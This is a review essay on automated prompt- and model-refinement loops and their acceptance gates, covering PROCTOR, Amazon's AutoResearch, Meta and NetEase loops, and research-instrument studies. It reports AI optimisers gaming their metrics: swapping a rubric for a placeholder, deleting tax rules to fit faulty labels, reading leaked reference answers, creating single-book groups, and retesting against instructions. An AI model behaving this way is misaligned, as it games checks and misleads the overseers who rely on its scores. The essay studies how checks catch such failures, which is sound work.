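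For example, suppose four programs have reference ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the programs perfectly but always rates them one point too high, so its error is 1. Giving every program a 3 reduces the error to 0.5, even though it can't distinguish the best program from the worst. The loop measured only how close the ratings were to the reference ratings. *SPEAR* (2026), which describes a similar loop for improving judges, mostly uses kappa, an agreement measure that corrects for chance, so a judge that gives every item the same rating scores zero. Counting an unreadable reply as a failure would also have stopped the placeholder.

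Faulty reference labels caused a different failure. A program that imported contract reviewers' decisions marked a clause as compliant whenever certain text was missing from its record, even if the reviewer's comment called the clause a violation. An agent correctly reported that one agreement lacked required tax clauses, but the loop counted this as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which improved agreement with the labels but made the agent worse at its job.

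### Separate roles and an acceptance rule

Wahi responded with a system called PROCTOR, which splits the work so that no component can both propose a change and apply it. Only the orchestrator has tools. It runs the tests, keeps the records and applies changes. Three other models work only with the text it sends them and keep no memory between iterations. A critic explains why cases failed but may not write prompt text. An optimiser drafts an edit but can't test it. A reviewer, which Wahi calls the Teacher, grades the edit on whether it generalises, preserves the prompt's structure, stays concise and gives instructions the agent can carry out.

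The orchestrator runs four mechanical checks on each edit before the reviewer sees it. The edit may add at most one example and change at most two instructions, or five if the critic has asked for a restructuring. It may not include instructions for the agent to read files or run commands. The edited prompt must still parse and specify the same output format.

Let C(p) be 1 if edit p passes all the mechanical checks, T(p) be 1 if the reviewer approves it, and R be the share of training cases that the agent passes. The loop applies p to the current prompt S only if

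C(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1,

and then keeps it only if

R(S + p) ≥ R(S).

If a check or the reviewer rejects an edit, the optimiser gets the reason and can try again, up to three times. After that the loop restores the last good prompt.

Wahi stresses that a mechanical rejection overrides the reviewer's approval and never the reverse. The formula is more symmetrical than that, because an edit must both pass every mechanical check and get the reviewer's approval.

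The last gate, R, relies on a model's judgement. In the two contract suites, which have 100 and 47 cases, a model decides whether each free-form answer satisfies a written requirement. In the compliance suites, a model compares the agent's explanation with the human reviewer's. An edit that adds wording the judging model scores highly raises R without breaking any of the four mechanical rules, so only the reviewer could stop it. Deleting the tax rules would also raise R, because R uses the faulty labels.

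The judge can also get priorities wrong. One contract clause had both an illegal 36-month initial term with automatic renewal and a stray semicolon. The agent reported the illegal term, but the judge failed the agent for not reporting the semicolon. Wahi lists such errors as an open problem, since no mechanical check can determine which of two defects matters more.

### Six rounds of judge calibration

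Wahi also tried to improve the judge. The table shows how often the code-quality judge's score exactly matched the reference score on 54 code directories. The counts are derived from the reported percentages.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
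| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for a similar leak in interface code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

The rewrites in rounds 2 to 5 addressed real faults. For instance, the judge had given 4 out of 5 to a library that contained live passwords and discarded every error message, and had praised its error handling as defensive. But none of the rewrites raised the number of exact matches above the original 25.

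Round 6 kept the rubric's wording but required the judge to write its explanation before its score. A language model produces text in order, so a judge that writes the score first can only justify it afterwards. Wahi concludes that a judge may ignore a rubric, which is advice, but cannot score first when the output order is fixed.

That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Round 6 had five more matches than round 5 and three more than the original rubric. Even if the new order had corrected five directories and made none worse, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.06. The drop in average error also supports it and may be stronger evidence, although Wahi gives no uncertainty range for it.

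The reference labels also come partly from a model. Senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to match their scores to within 0.3 points on average scored the other 39. Most of the table therefore measures agreement between models. Wahi acknowledges this and notes that it puts a model in the position the paper argues against.

The prompt that reached 51.9% overall had reached 80% on the 15 directories used to tune it. That would be 12 matches out of 15, compared with 16 out of 39 (41%) on the rest. Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, but the two groups also had different labellers, which may explain some of it.

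The position of an instruction may also have mattered. An agent without file access kept trying to open a reference document, as its prompt instructed, and timed out on four cases. The optimiser added an instruction not to open the document, placed below the original one, and this fixed two cases. Moving the new instruction above the original and stating that it took priority fixed all four. Either the position or the wording could be responsible, since both changed, but this is a further reason to randomise the order of the criteria when testing priorities written into a prompt.

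### Thirteen rejections

Over about fifty iterations, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| Edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Edit added too many examples | 2 |
| Edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| Agent passed a case that no honest agent could pass | 1 |

Wahi presents each one as a bad change that the automatic gates stopped, but the rest of the paper supports this for only some of them. By Wahi's own account, the loop promoted the placeholder and a person discovered it. The two edits with too many examples occurred because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples while the mechanical check allowed one.

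In early runs, agents could access stored reference answers, and their scores were perfect. An impossible case revealed the leak. Its reference answer was so badly wrong that no sound analysis would produce it, so an agent that gave it must have seen it. Wahi has since removed the agents' access and now plants impossible cases, so a perfect score is a warning sign.

The six reversals are the most informative rows. Those edits passed the mechanical checks and the reviewer approved them, but the agent then scored worse. In one suite, its pass rate fell from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewer only reads an edit, which does not show how the agent will behave, so the drops appeared only when the tests were rerun. Some of the six may have been noise, because the rule rejects a drop of one case and rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by that much.

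The scan for forbidden commands recognises only the phrasings on its list. The optimiser also retains the reviewer's objections across retries, so an edit approved on the third attempt may be better, or may just suit this reviewer. Wahi limits retries partly for this reason but has not measured the drift. One could compare the held-out gains of edits approved immediately with those of edits approved after objections, but difficult cases probably need more attempts anyway, which could confound the comparison.

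The suites are too small for much of a held-out check. PROCTOR sets no cases aside in the seven of ten suites that have fewer than 20. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers the match unlikely to be a coincidence and defends it as evidence of generalisation, but the held-out gain is only two more passes, compared with nine in training.

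### An agent that never questioned its metric

PROCTOR's checks protect the loop from bad edits, but they don't test whether the pass rate is a good metric. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a case at Amazon where the metric was a poor guide. They spent twelve weeks applying AutoResearch, Andrej Karpathy's refinement loop for model-training programs, to two book recommendation systems.

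One system sorts millions of books into nested groups. Its main score, weighted coherence, is

0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3,

where L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarity of books in the same group at the top three levels. The agent found that it could raise the score by allowing more groups. Small groups contain more similar books, but many of the deepest groups ended up with a single book, which made the hierarchy useless for browsing. The researchers responded by restricting the number of levels and adding a measure of how usable the groups were.

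Chandran and colleagues call this metric fixation. As a measure of it, they report that none of 15 runs, totalling over 150 experiments, met all three of their criteria: coherence, genre purity and median group size. They also take this result as evidence that the criteria inherently conflict. If the criteria do conflict, an agent that questioned the metric would also have failed to meet all three, so the result is weak evidence of fixation. The growth in the number of groups is better evidence.

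The researchers reduced the problem by reporting several metrics to the agent, explaining in its instructions why each one mattered to users, and having people check the results between runs. They do not measure how much each practice helped, and the agent still had a single score to optimise. The agent also did not always follow written explanations. Its instructions said that training for 100 passes over the data caused overfitting and told it not to test this again, but it did so at least six times.

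The best coherence followed a change of approach by the researchers.

| Phase | Direction | Best coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Engineers tune by hand | 0.348 |
| 1 | Agent searches for a better design | 0.691 |
| 2 | Researchers add more books and a genre measure | 0.692 |
| 3 | Researchers switch to data on book content only | 0.633 |
| 4 | Researchers combine content with customer behaviour | 0.735 |

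Chandran and colleagues conclude that an agent works well within an approach but needs someone else to change it. The table supports this only moderately. The agent made by far the largest gain by itself, and the researchers' change in phase 3 lowered the score before their change in phase 4 raised it. Similarity also depends on how the system represents each book, which changed between phases, so part of the rise to 0.735 may reflect a different scale. Coherence is also the score that the agent had already inflated with tiny groups.

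They also conclude that the agent never questioned the metric. They acknowledge that this was partly by design, because the agent could change the training but not the evaluation. It could still have objected in its notes, though nobody seems to have asked it to. In the other Amazon system, an agent did look beyond its score. It noticed that about 83% of books had no representation because no customer had bought them together with another book, and it built a fallback that used their text. Its instructions included statistics that revealed the gap. This is a single case, but it suggests that agents may notice what a score leaves out if the loop gives them the relevant data.

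Li, Liang and Raj (2026), in *MLE Agents*, describe a similar problem at Meta, where agents improved the model that ranks search suggestions. The first loop optimised a measure of click prediction that gave too much weight to easily predicted results, and gains on it did not reliably carry over to real use. Engineers diagnosed this and replaced the measure with a weighted score that had matched earlier user tests.

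The Meta team then tested the finished model on live traffic, an outside measure that the PROCTOR and Amazon reports lack. People made 0.23% more searches (95% interval ±0.15 points), but the suggestions took longer to appear. Speed was not part of the score, and Li and colleagues note that an agent optimising only for quality will not reveal such a trade-off. The engineers decided the gain was worth the delay.

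### Accepted changes that did not add up

A loop with a reasonable metric and a held-out gate can still accept changes that achieve nothing. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) gives an unusually complete record of this, though from a benchmark rather than a live product. The agent answers questions about long chat histories. After each round, fixed detectors sort its failures by cause, such as relevant evidence that never reached the model or evidence that the model received but misused. The loop then edits the part of the system that could fix the most common treatable cause.

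Nakajima doesn't let the loop rewrite these detectors, because an optimiser able to change its own measurements could "move its own goalposts". The detectors use the benchmark's record of where the evidence is, so they would not work on live questions, where nobody has marked it.

An edit must first reduce the targeted kind of failure on 50 questions without lowering overall accuracy on them. It must then not lower accuracy on 100 other questions. Nakajima ran the loop on five random splits of the benchmark, each identified by its seed.

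| Seed | Accepted changes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers fixed | Answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 74% | 82% | 10 | 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 77% | 83% | 8 | 2 |
| 23 | 1 | 71% | 76% | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 78% | 88% | 11 | 1 |
| 101 | 6 | 78% | 79% | 7 | 6 |

With seed 101, the loop accepted six changes, the most of any seed, but improved the least. Five of the changes were prompt edits, with measured gains of 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 percentage points. These gains sum to 18 points, but the system finished one point above its starting level. The loop measured each edit against the system without that edit, and later edits reworked questions that earlier ones had already addressed. Accuracy also varied by an estimated 2 to 4 points between identical runs, and the gate accepted any edit that did not measurably lower accuracy.

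Nakajima proposes requiring a gain of about 2 points and stopping once gains level off, and predicts that the run would then have stopped at its peak. That is hard to know, because the first accepted prompt edit gained only 1 point, so the higher threshold would have rejected it and changed everything that followed. Another reason for caution is that Hu and Tang compared several stricter acceptance rules with plain keep-if-better in a preregistered study, and none improved final held-out accuracy over whole runs.

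Of the 44 candidate edits, 27 failed on the first 50 questions and only two failed on the other 100, which served as the held-out gate. That is fewer than Nakajima's summary implies when it credits the gate with rejecting many overfitted edits. Results on those 100 questions also determined which edits were kept, so the accuracies in the table are not a clean held-out check on the finished systems.

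The accepted prompts also show signs of fitting to the benchmark. One included an instruction to use the most recent value for any "knowledge update" question. The model then got a question wrong that it had previously answered correctly, about how many times someone had worn a pair of shoes, because the answer required adding up occasions. Every accepted prompt included an instruction not to tell the user that no answer could be found. A language model graded the answers, and Nakajima concedes that it may have scored confident answers higher.

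Larger loops can also accumulate changes that bring no real improvement. In *AutoLR*, Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026) examined 1,586 evaluations from a loop that improves recommendations in an app run by the Chinese games company NetEase. The loop has gates on several protected metrics, but each change it keeps becomes the baseline for the next comparison, so lucky results can add up to apparent progress. Zhang and colleagues call this a "KEEP ratchet". An option to require gains larger than the measured noise was switched off, so one lucky run was enough to change the baseline.

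The Meta loop allowed for noise, but probably not enough. Li and colleagues required a gain of at least 0.0005, based on the average difference between repeated runs of the same model. If such differences follow a normal distribution, a change with no effect would pass about 21% of the time. The loop accepted 325 of its 1,097 candidates (29.6%), so chance may explain many of the acceptances. If all 325 gains had been real and additive, the score would have improved by at least 0.16. It improved by 0.022, partly because not every accepted change went into the final model. Li and colleagues describe the acceptances as search decisions, and they relied on the live test to judge the result.

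### The missing comparison

These reports show that checks caught some real failures, but not how often bad changes would have survived without the checks, or how many good changes the checks blocked. PROCTOR's thirteen rejections in fifty iterations might have prevented a great deal of damage, or people might have noticed most of it anyway. Wahi leaves the comparison with a control optimiser to a separate paper.

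The other reports have similar gaps. Chandran and colleagues support their extra agents by comparing successive stages of one campaign. The main score of the second Amazon system was 4.17% with one agent, 5.48% after they added an agent that repaired code, and 6.90% after they added one that suggested new directions. Later stages also built on earlier discoveries, so the new agents may account for only part of the improvement. The 6.90% is also the best result from 11 evaluation dates, which averaged 6.18%. Zhang and colleagues list nine launches with positive results among users but don't report how many candidates failed with users, and they state that a false acceptance rate can't be calculated from their data. Nakajima did not run the loop without its diagnostic step.

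*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) makes the kind of comparison these reports lack, on benchmarks where agents work with electronic health records. Its loop writes short instructions based on the agent's failures. Before adding one, it reruns up to 36 earlier cases, half of them passes and half failures. The loop adds the instruction only if the instruction fixes more cases than it breaks and the agent fails no more of the earlier passes than in a fresh run without the instruction.

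With this gate, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b went from solving 40.6% of test tasks to 88.8%. When Moll and colleagues removed the validation, writing instructions worked no better than having no instructions. This is good evidence that a gate can be responsible for most of a loop's gain. However, the benchmark compares answers and records with known correct ones, so the gate had a more reliable signal than a model's opinion of a contract. When Moll and colleagues added the gate to five other methods, all five improved on familiar kinds of task but none on unfamiliar ones, so a gate's value depends on the loop around it.

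In the preregistered study by Hu and Tang, loops that selected on 16 test items finished with scores 13 to 20 percentage points above their held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Most of PROCTOR's suites are close to the smaller size, although its runs were shorter and considered fewer candidates, which should reduce the inflation. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 items the loop had never used removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A team with 17 labelled cases would need nearly four times as many new ones for this check.

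## Case studies of research instruments: experts, theory and data as the final check

Researchers who build an instrument, such as a codebook or a survey scale, need it to score well and to measure what it should according to their theory. They usually have few labelled cases for checking either. In several projects from 2026, a language model proposed or revised the instrument. An expert could overrule the model in one project, and a statistical test could in others.

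### Agreement at the midpoint

*LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (June 2026) concerns Bayesian models in cognitive science, which describe people as combining prior beliefs with new evidence according to the rules of probability. Realists think the brain actually does these calculations, while instrumentalists regard the models as useful mathematical tools. Authors rarely say which view they hold, so a coder has to infer it from their wording.

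The study's codebook gives each quote a realism score from 0 to 100, divided into seven bands. The Weak Realist band, for example, runs from 11 to 27 and covers authors who think the models are best understood as tools. A coder picks the band from four features of the wording: what the sentence is about, what it claims, how firmly, and on what evidence. The coder then chooses one of five positions within the band: the midpoint, or 4 or 8 points above or below it.

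One expert extracted 251 quotes from 15 articles and coded them all. The researchers used 151 quotes to tune the prompt, 50 for development and 50 as a held-out test. An agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, made more than fifty attempts to improve the prompt over twelve versions. Three other models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview) coded the quotes, all using the same prompt.

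The agent's score was the harmonic mean of two measures of agreement. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement on the numerical scores, and Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on the bands, corrected for chance. The harmonic mean penalises an edit that improves one measure at the expense of the other. The two measures moved in opposite directions in 24% of the 21 edits that the researchers compared.

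Version 5 scored 0.81 on the held-out quotes, but the models had placed 99% of records exactly at the midpoint of a band. Two coders who choose the same band agree perfectly if both use its midpoint. If they use all five positions, they can differ by up to 16 points within that band, about as much as the 14 or 17 points between neighbouring midpoints. A midpoint is also a safe guess when the other coder is an expert who uses the whole band, because it is at most 8 points off. The held-out test did not expose the problem because the models also used midpoints on new quotes.

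Midpoint scoring may be reasonable, since a coder who can't judge the finer position should probably choose the midpoint. Every prompt before version 8 produced midpoints at least 97% of the time, so midpoint scoring doesn't explain why version 5 scored higher than the versions around it. More likely, it inflated the scores of all the early versions.

The researchers responded by adding diagnostic checks. In the final form of the loop, a new prompt had to pass four gates, each measured against the current best prompt on the tuning quotes:

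- The combined score must rise.
- The share of scores away from the midpoint may fall by at most 2 percentage points.
- Agreement on the position within a band may fall by at most 0.02, and never below −0.05.
- The number of records that still break the codebook's formal rules after automatic correction may rise by at most one.

The share of scores away from the midpoint rose from about 10% in version 8 to 56% in version 9, when such checks first applied, and the combined score fell. But the gate on positions within a band is weak. Zero on this measure means agreement no better than chance, and the gate would pass a prompt that scored zero if the previous prompt did too. The gates make the models use the finer positions without ensuring that those positions are informative. The floors also move with the current best prompt, so small losses can add up.

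It is hard to tell how much the gates contributed in the final search. The loop accepted one edit, which raised the starting prompt's score on the tuning quotes from 0.768 to 0.791. It rejected the next three, which scored 0.789, 0.775 and 0.774. All three were below 0.791, so a plain keep-if-better rule would have rejected them too.

### A prompt that contained the answer

The expert also found that earlier prompts gave away the expected result. The prompts named Weak Realist as the default band and listed the rough frequency the researchers expected for each band. When a case was unclear, a model could follow these cues and usually give the same answer as the others. The cues also made the study circular, because it aimed partly to measure how common each view is. Removing them lowered the combined score by about 0.04.

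Some of the same influence may remain. Under the one edit the loop accepted afterwards, the models code a quote as Weak Realist if it merely describes or applies a Bayesian model. Some of these quotes arguably belong in the codebook's Agnostic band, which is for authors who use Bayesian mathematics without taking a position. When the three models coded 6,858 quotes from 210 articles, 68% came out as Weak Realist. The rule is more defensible than a default because it applies to a stated kind of sentence, but the 68% depends partly on it.

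The final prompt scored 0.81 on the development quotes and 0.76 on the held-out ones, with an ICC of 0.79 and an alpha of 0.74. If the ICC behaves like an ordinary correlation, its 95% interval with 50 quotes is roughly 0.66 to 0.88. The researchers also scored nearly every version on the held-out quotes, including the version whose suspicious 0.81 prompted the new gates, so they describe the procedure as internal validation, not a fully external benchmark. Only one expert coded the quotes, so nobody knows how well two experts would have agreed.

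On the large set of quotes, the models' agreement was high overall (ICC 0.80) but low for the 859 quotes in the three middle bands (0.14). The ICC tends to fall when all the items lie close together on the scale, which explains part of the gap. Even so, the instrument is least reliable on the hedged passages, where a theory of the difference between realism and instrumentalism matters most.

The researchers note that the expert found both faults, and that both had raised the score. An agent that sees only the score has no reason to look for faults that raise it.

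### Causal graphs with a statistical veto

CauScientist, the causal graph loop from Peng and colleagues, uses data as the final check by keeping the language model's edits only if they improve the BIC, its measure of statistical fit. On the largest test network, the loop's final graph was about 18 corrections from the true graph, far closer than the model got alone. However, the starting graph, which came from a statistical algorithm, was already 19.4 corrections away, so the loop's edits account for only a small part of the improvement. With a different starting algorithm and the larger of two models, the loop ended slightly further from the true graph than that algorithm alone (31.2 corrections compared with 30.0).

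The veto can also do harm. On the smallest network, with five variables and four true arrows, the language model alone drew the correct graph in every run. The loop with the weaker starting algorithm found all four arrows but added an average of 1.2 false ones, or 2.4 with the smaller model. The loop uses the BIC to choose the starting graph and to decide on every later edit, so unless the model's first guess was worse in those runs, a wrong graph must have scored at least as well on the BIC as the right one. One possible cause is error in the small neural network that estimates each graph's fit.

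Peng and colleagues defend the BIC with a separate test. They applied random edits to the true graph to make 100 damaged ones, and found a correlation of about 0.85 between the BIC and the number of structural errors. This is good evidence that the BIC can be used to distinguish badly wrong graphs from nearly right ones. It is weaker evidence about the loop, because the loop selects graphs by their BIC, while the test graphs were produced by random edits.

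### Survey constructs that must predict behaviour

Wang and Sharma (2026), in *AI-Assisted Economic Measurement from Survey Instruments*, apply a similar principle, which they call "econometrics-as-arbiter". They used a survey that asked 7,674 US public employees whether they would stop earning further benefits in their current guaranteed-income pension in exchange for employer payments into an investment account. A language model read the questions, but not the answers, and proposed constructs such as financial literacy. It then divided each question's weight among the constructs.

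Each construct had to improve predictions of people's choices on data not used to fit the prediction model. Wang and Sharma measured this by the change in AUC, which here is the probability that the model ranks someone who accepted the switch above someone who refused. Their rules allow four outcomes:

- Retain a construct if its gains are stable and it is distinct from the others.
- Refine it if it adds nothing because it overlaps with another construct.
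- Defer judgement if the survey has too few questions or answers to measure it.
- Discard it if it keeps failing and refinement doesn't help.

The strongest construct, which combined a person's years with the employer and the years they expected to stay, raised the AUC by 0.114. Financial literacy raised it by 0.082. Perceived generosity of the current pension added nothing, and its scores correlated at 0.948 with those for financial literacy.

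The two measures overlapped because they shared three questions, about the pension people expected and how much their employer paid in. These questions made up all of the perceived generosity measure and 86% of the weight in the financial literacy score. The other 14% came from the balance of the person's retirement account and the perceived stability of the plan. The survey also tested people's knowledge of interest, inflation and investment risk, but the score used none of those questions.

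The construct called financial literacy therefore passed the prediction test without measuring financial literacy. Its score does predict choices, but the test can't show whether the name is accurate. Wang and Sharma fixed the overlap by tying literacy to the quiz and splitting generosity into the value of the benefit and the employer's contribution. Their final summary still lists the original literacy score as a strong predictor. The two new constructs together raised the AUC by only 0.003. Adding plan stability raised it by another 0.019, but the model had already proposed stability as a separate construct in the first round.

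A placebo test casts more doubt on the model's contribution. Wang and Sharma kept each question's weights but shuffled the constructs they belonged to, which removed their meaning without changing the complexity. If the model's interpretation of the questions mattered, the real assignment should have clearly beaten the shuffled ones. It did only slightly better than the average shuffled version. 30% of the shuffled versions did at least as well at predicting who would switch, and 20% at predicting the employer contribution people would require.

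### Five experts and five test questions

A Q-matrix is a table that shows which skills or misconceptions each question in a test involves. In *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had language models write Q-matrices for a 26-question physics test on heat and temperature. They judged each matrix by how well a neural network could use it to predict the answers of about 614 students.

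The researchers improved the prompt in stages. One version supplied a list of known misconceptions. The next added rules against marking a misconception just because it shared a keyword with the question. For the last version, five physics education researchers with doctorates annotated the same five questions and explained their reasoning. The prompt then included examples they had agreed on. The table shows the results for GPT-5's most confident labels. RMSE measures prediction error, so lower is better.

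| Q-matrix | AUC | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Original matrix by the test's developers | 0.717 | 0.400 |
| GPT-5, list of misconceptions | 0.715 | 0.549 |
| GPT-5, with rules added | 0.727 | 0.398 |
| GPT-5, with expert examples added | 0.780 | 0.386 |

The last step gives the best estimate of what the experts added, because the earlier prompt already had the list and the rules. For GPT-5, this step raised the AUC by 0.053, a large gain from five annotated questions. But RMSE improved for only three of the six models and got very slightly worse for the other three. The AUC of 0.780 is also the highest among 54 combinations of model, prompt and confidence level, so it probably overstates the benefit. Zhang and colleagues did not test examples written by non-experts or by a model, which might have helped as much.

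The study also shows that using data as the final check requires choosing a measure of fit. With the rules in place but no expert examples, including GPT-4o's less confident labels improved AUC from 0.704 to 0.734 but worsened RMSE from 0.394 to 0.413. A refinement loop would therefore keep those labels if it maximised AUC and drop them if it minimised RMSE. Zhang and colleagues caution that better fit doesn't show that a matrix describes how students think.

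### Should theory or data rank first?

The argument for ranking data first is that a test on new data can contradict a language model's theory, however plausible it sounds. The model's guess at the largest causal graph was badly wrong even though it could draw on the variables' meanings, and more reasoning from the same knowledge might not have corrected it. Experts can be wrong in similar ways. Specialists developed the physics test, yet matrices from GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B both predicted students' answers better than the developers' own matrix did.

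Someone who ranks theory first can reply that rival theories often score equally on a measure of fit. If two variables have r and s possible values, a graph with an arrow from one to the other needs rs − 1 parameters whichever way the arrow points. Both graphs also fit observational data equally well, so their BIC is identical. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem with simulated experiments that set each variable in turn, which researchers can rarely do with people. In a survey, the direction of an arrow usually has to come from theory.

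Theory also helps researchers check what an instrument measures. An instrument can predict well, or produce high agreement, while measuring something other than what it is named for, as happened with the midpoint scores and the financial literacy construct. Under Pita's rule that the theory must justify every term, comparing the questions with the definition would have revealed the financial literacy problem.

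Those who make data the final check reply that people can use a theory to protect their mistakes. A researcher who can overrule any result that conflicts with the theory will never learn that the theory is wrong. The theory may also be too vague to rule out many results, and then giving it priority over the data leaves the decision to the researcher's taste.

Distinguishing the theory's role in each study resolves much of this dispute. In the causal graph loop, the theory is a guess about what causes what. Evidence could show that the guess is wrong, so data should be able to overrule it, provided the score can distinguish the alternatives. In the stance study, the theory defines realism. Low agreement could show that coders find the definition hard to apply, but high agreement could not show that it is correct. The labels in that study were also one expert's application of the same theory,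 so agreement with them was not an independent test of it.

An instrument like the pension survey needs two checks. The first uses theory to judge whether the questions fit the definition of financial literacy, and the second uses data to test whether financial literacy predicts pension choices. If each check were a separate gate, passing one would not make up for failing the other, so a survey that predicted well would still fail if its construct were mislabelled. Neither check has to rank above the other overall.

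Cases are difficult when data suggest that the theory draws a distinction people don't make. Shared questions explained the correlation of 0.948 between literacy and generosity, which could otherwise have looked like such a case. If two constructs with no shared questions were that closely correlated in several surveys, it would be reasonable to merge them even if the theory distinguishes them.

### Model reviewers

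Expert time is scarce, so some researchers have tried using models as critics. In *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2026) imitate peer debriefing, in which a colleague with no stake in a study reviews its coding. One model codes a set of interviews and writes a memo identifying uncertain results. Reviewer models then keep, rename, move, merge or split the codes. One reviewer favours established theoretical concepts, one stays close to the participants' words, and one looks for codes that could guide a practical decision. If an interviewee says that colleagues blame each other for bugs, the theory reviewer might code this as a lack of psychological safety.

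The table shows the results for GPT-5 on 39 interviews about Scrum, a way of organising software teams. The match rate is the share of the model's codes that resemble at least one human code. Recall is the share of human codes that the model found. Diversity is the share of the model's codes left after removing near-duplicates.

| Reviewer | Match rate | Recall | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 70.6% | 25.9% |
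| No assigned perspective | 32.3% | 70.6% | 15.2% |
| Theory | 44.4% | 82.4% | 14.3% |
| Practical use | 46.9% | 76.5% | 11.2% |
| Participants' words | 28.2% | 88.2% | 18.0% |

A second pass with no assigned perspective accounts for some of the improvement, but the theory and practical reviewers improved the results more. But across the whole study, which used three models and three sets of codes, the theory reviewer lowered recall in six of the nine combinations and raised it in one. It also lowered the match rate for broad themes with all three models, from 80.0% to 64.5% for GPT-5.

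The measure of matching is lenient. Lin and colleagues rescale cosine similarity and count 0.7 as a match, which corresponds to an ordinary cosine of only 0.4. A general, abstract code can probably reach that threshold more easily than a specific one, and the theory reviewer tends to merge codes and make them more abstract. The researchers leave human evaluation of the revisions to future work. The reviewer's instructions also favour theoretical language in general but include no particular theory that could rule out an edit, so the study is not strong evidence about theory-driven revision.

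Model critics may also share the habits of the model they review. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, November 2026) proposes an audit of how much a set of categories depends on the model that wrote it. The researcher first fixes the texts and gives every model the same sample, from which each writes a codebook. Every model then codes all the texts several times, both with its own codebook and with a shared one. Finally, the researcher compares the codebooks' structure, the agreement within and between models, and how evenly the models use the codes, and relates the differences to the conclusions they want to draw.

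Tamme and colleagues had eight models write codebooks for groups of workplace interviews, 668 interviews in all. The codebooks averaged between 15 and 25 codes, depending on the model. For one group of interviews, Claude Haiku 4.5 treated 15 of its 16 codes as scales with ordered levels, while DeepSeek v4-pro treated none of its 27 that way. Each model was consistent when it repeated the coding (alpha 0.76 to 0.92), but different models using the same codebook agreed less (about 0.69). A researcher who checked only one model's consistency would therefore have been too confident in the coding. Because each model wrote only one codebook per group of interviews, some of the differences in structure may be chance.

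The audit measures reliability without a human reference, so it can't identify the best codebook. It would also have had difficulty detecting the faults in the stance study. A default band in the prompt makes different models agree more, which an audit of agreement would count as an improvement. The midpoint habit would have appeared only if the audit had examined positions within a category, and Tamme and colleagues did not analyse the ordered levels they recorded.

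### The limits of human critique

The stance study is the best evidence here that human critique can find problems that don't show up in a score, but it also shows how slowly this can happen. The midpoint habit was there from the first version, but the researchers didn't measure it until version 8. The cues that gave away the expected answer stayed in the prompt until version 12. As in the production loops where people reviewed results between runs, the agent could do a lot of work on a faulty basis before anyone checked.

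Reading more outputs might not have helped, because a single quote scored at the midpoint of the right band looks reasonable. The problem shows only in the distribution of scores. The expert later checked 100 of the final classifications and found no systematic departures from the codebook. That is reassuring about individual codes, but if a fault affected 3% of them, there would be about a 5% chance that a sample of 100 included no examples of it.

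*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* proposes saving expert time by sending experts only the cases on which models disagree. This is a sensible way to find unclear definitions, but it would probably have missed both faults in the stance study, because each fault made the models agree more.

Money and time limit how thorough the critique can be. The stance researchers could not find a second expert trained on their codebook within their budget and schedule. Zhang and colleagues needed five specialists to annotate five questions, though they argue that this effort need not grow with the length of the test. People also need something to check their revisions against. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* cites a study in which 20 people revised prompts for labelling data without reference labels. Only nine had improved accuracy after four or more rounds.

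Zhang and colleagues note that experts can overlook mistakes that beginners make, and that they often disagree on how to fill in the same Q-matrix. An expert may also favour a theory and revise the instrument until it gives the expected result. Tai and Li limit that freedom in their codebook audit. They first decide whether a pattern of errors comes from the model, from inconsistent reference labels, from a judgement that the codebook leaves open, or from a repairable fault in the codebook. They revise the codebook only for repairable faults, and they specify the revisions before testing them on held-out data. The diagnosis still depends on human judgement, but the expert can't keep adjusting a definition until the test result looks right.

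The stance study had less protection of this kind, because the researchers wrote the gates after seeing the failures, and the same expert labelled the quotes and audited the results. Its main finding about the field is that articles on perception and movement score 8.8 points higher on realism than articles on higher cognition. The researchers say this confirms a long-held intuition. The difference may be real, or the expert may have built that intuition into the instrument through the labels. The difference stayed between 8.5 and 9.0 points when the researchers left out each model in turn, but all three models used the same prompt, which the agent had tuned to one person's labels.
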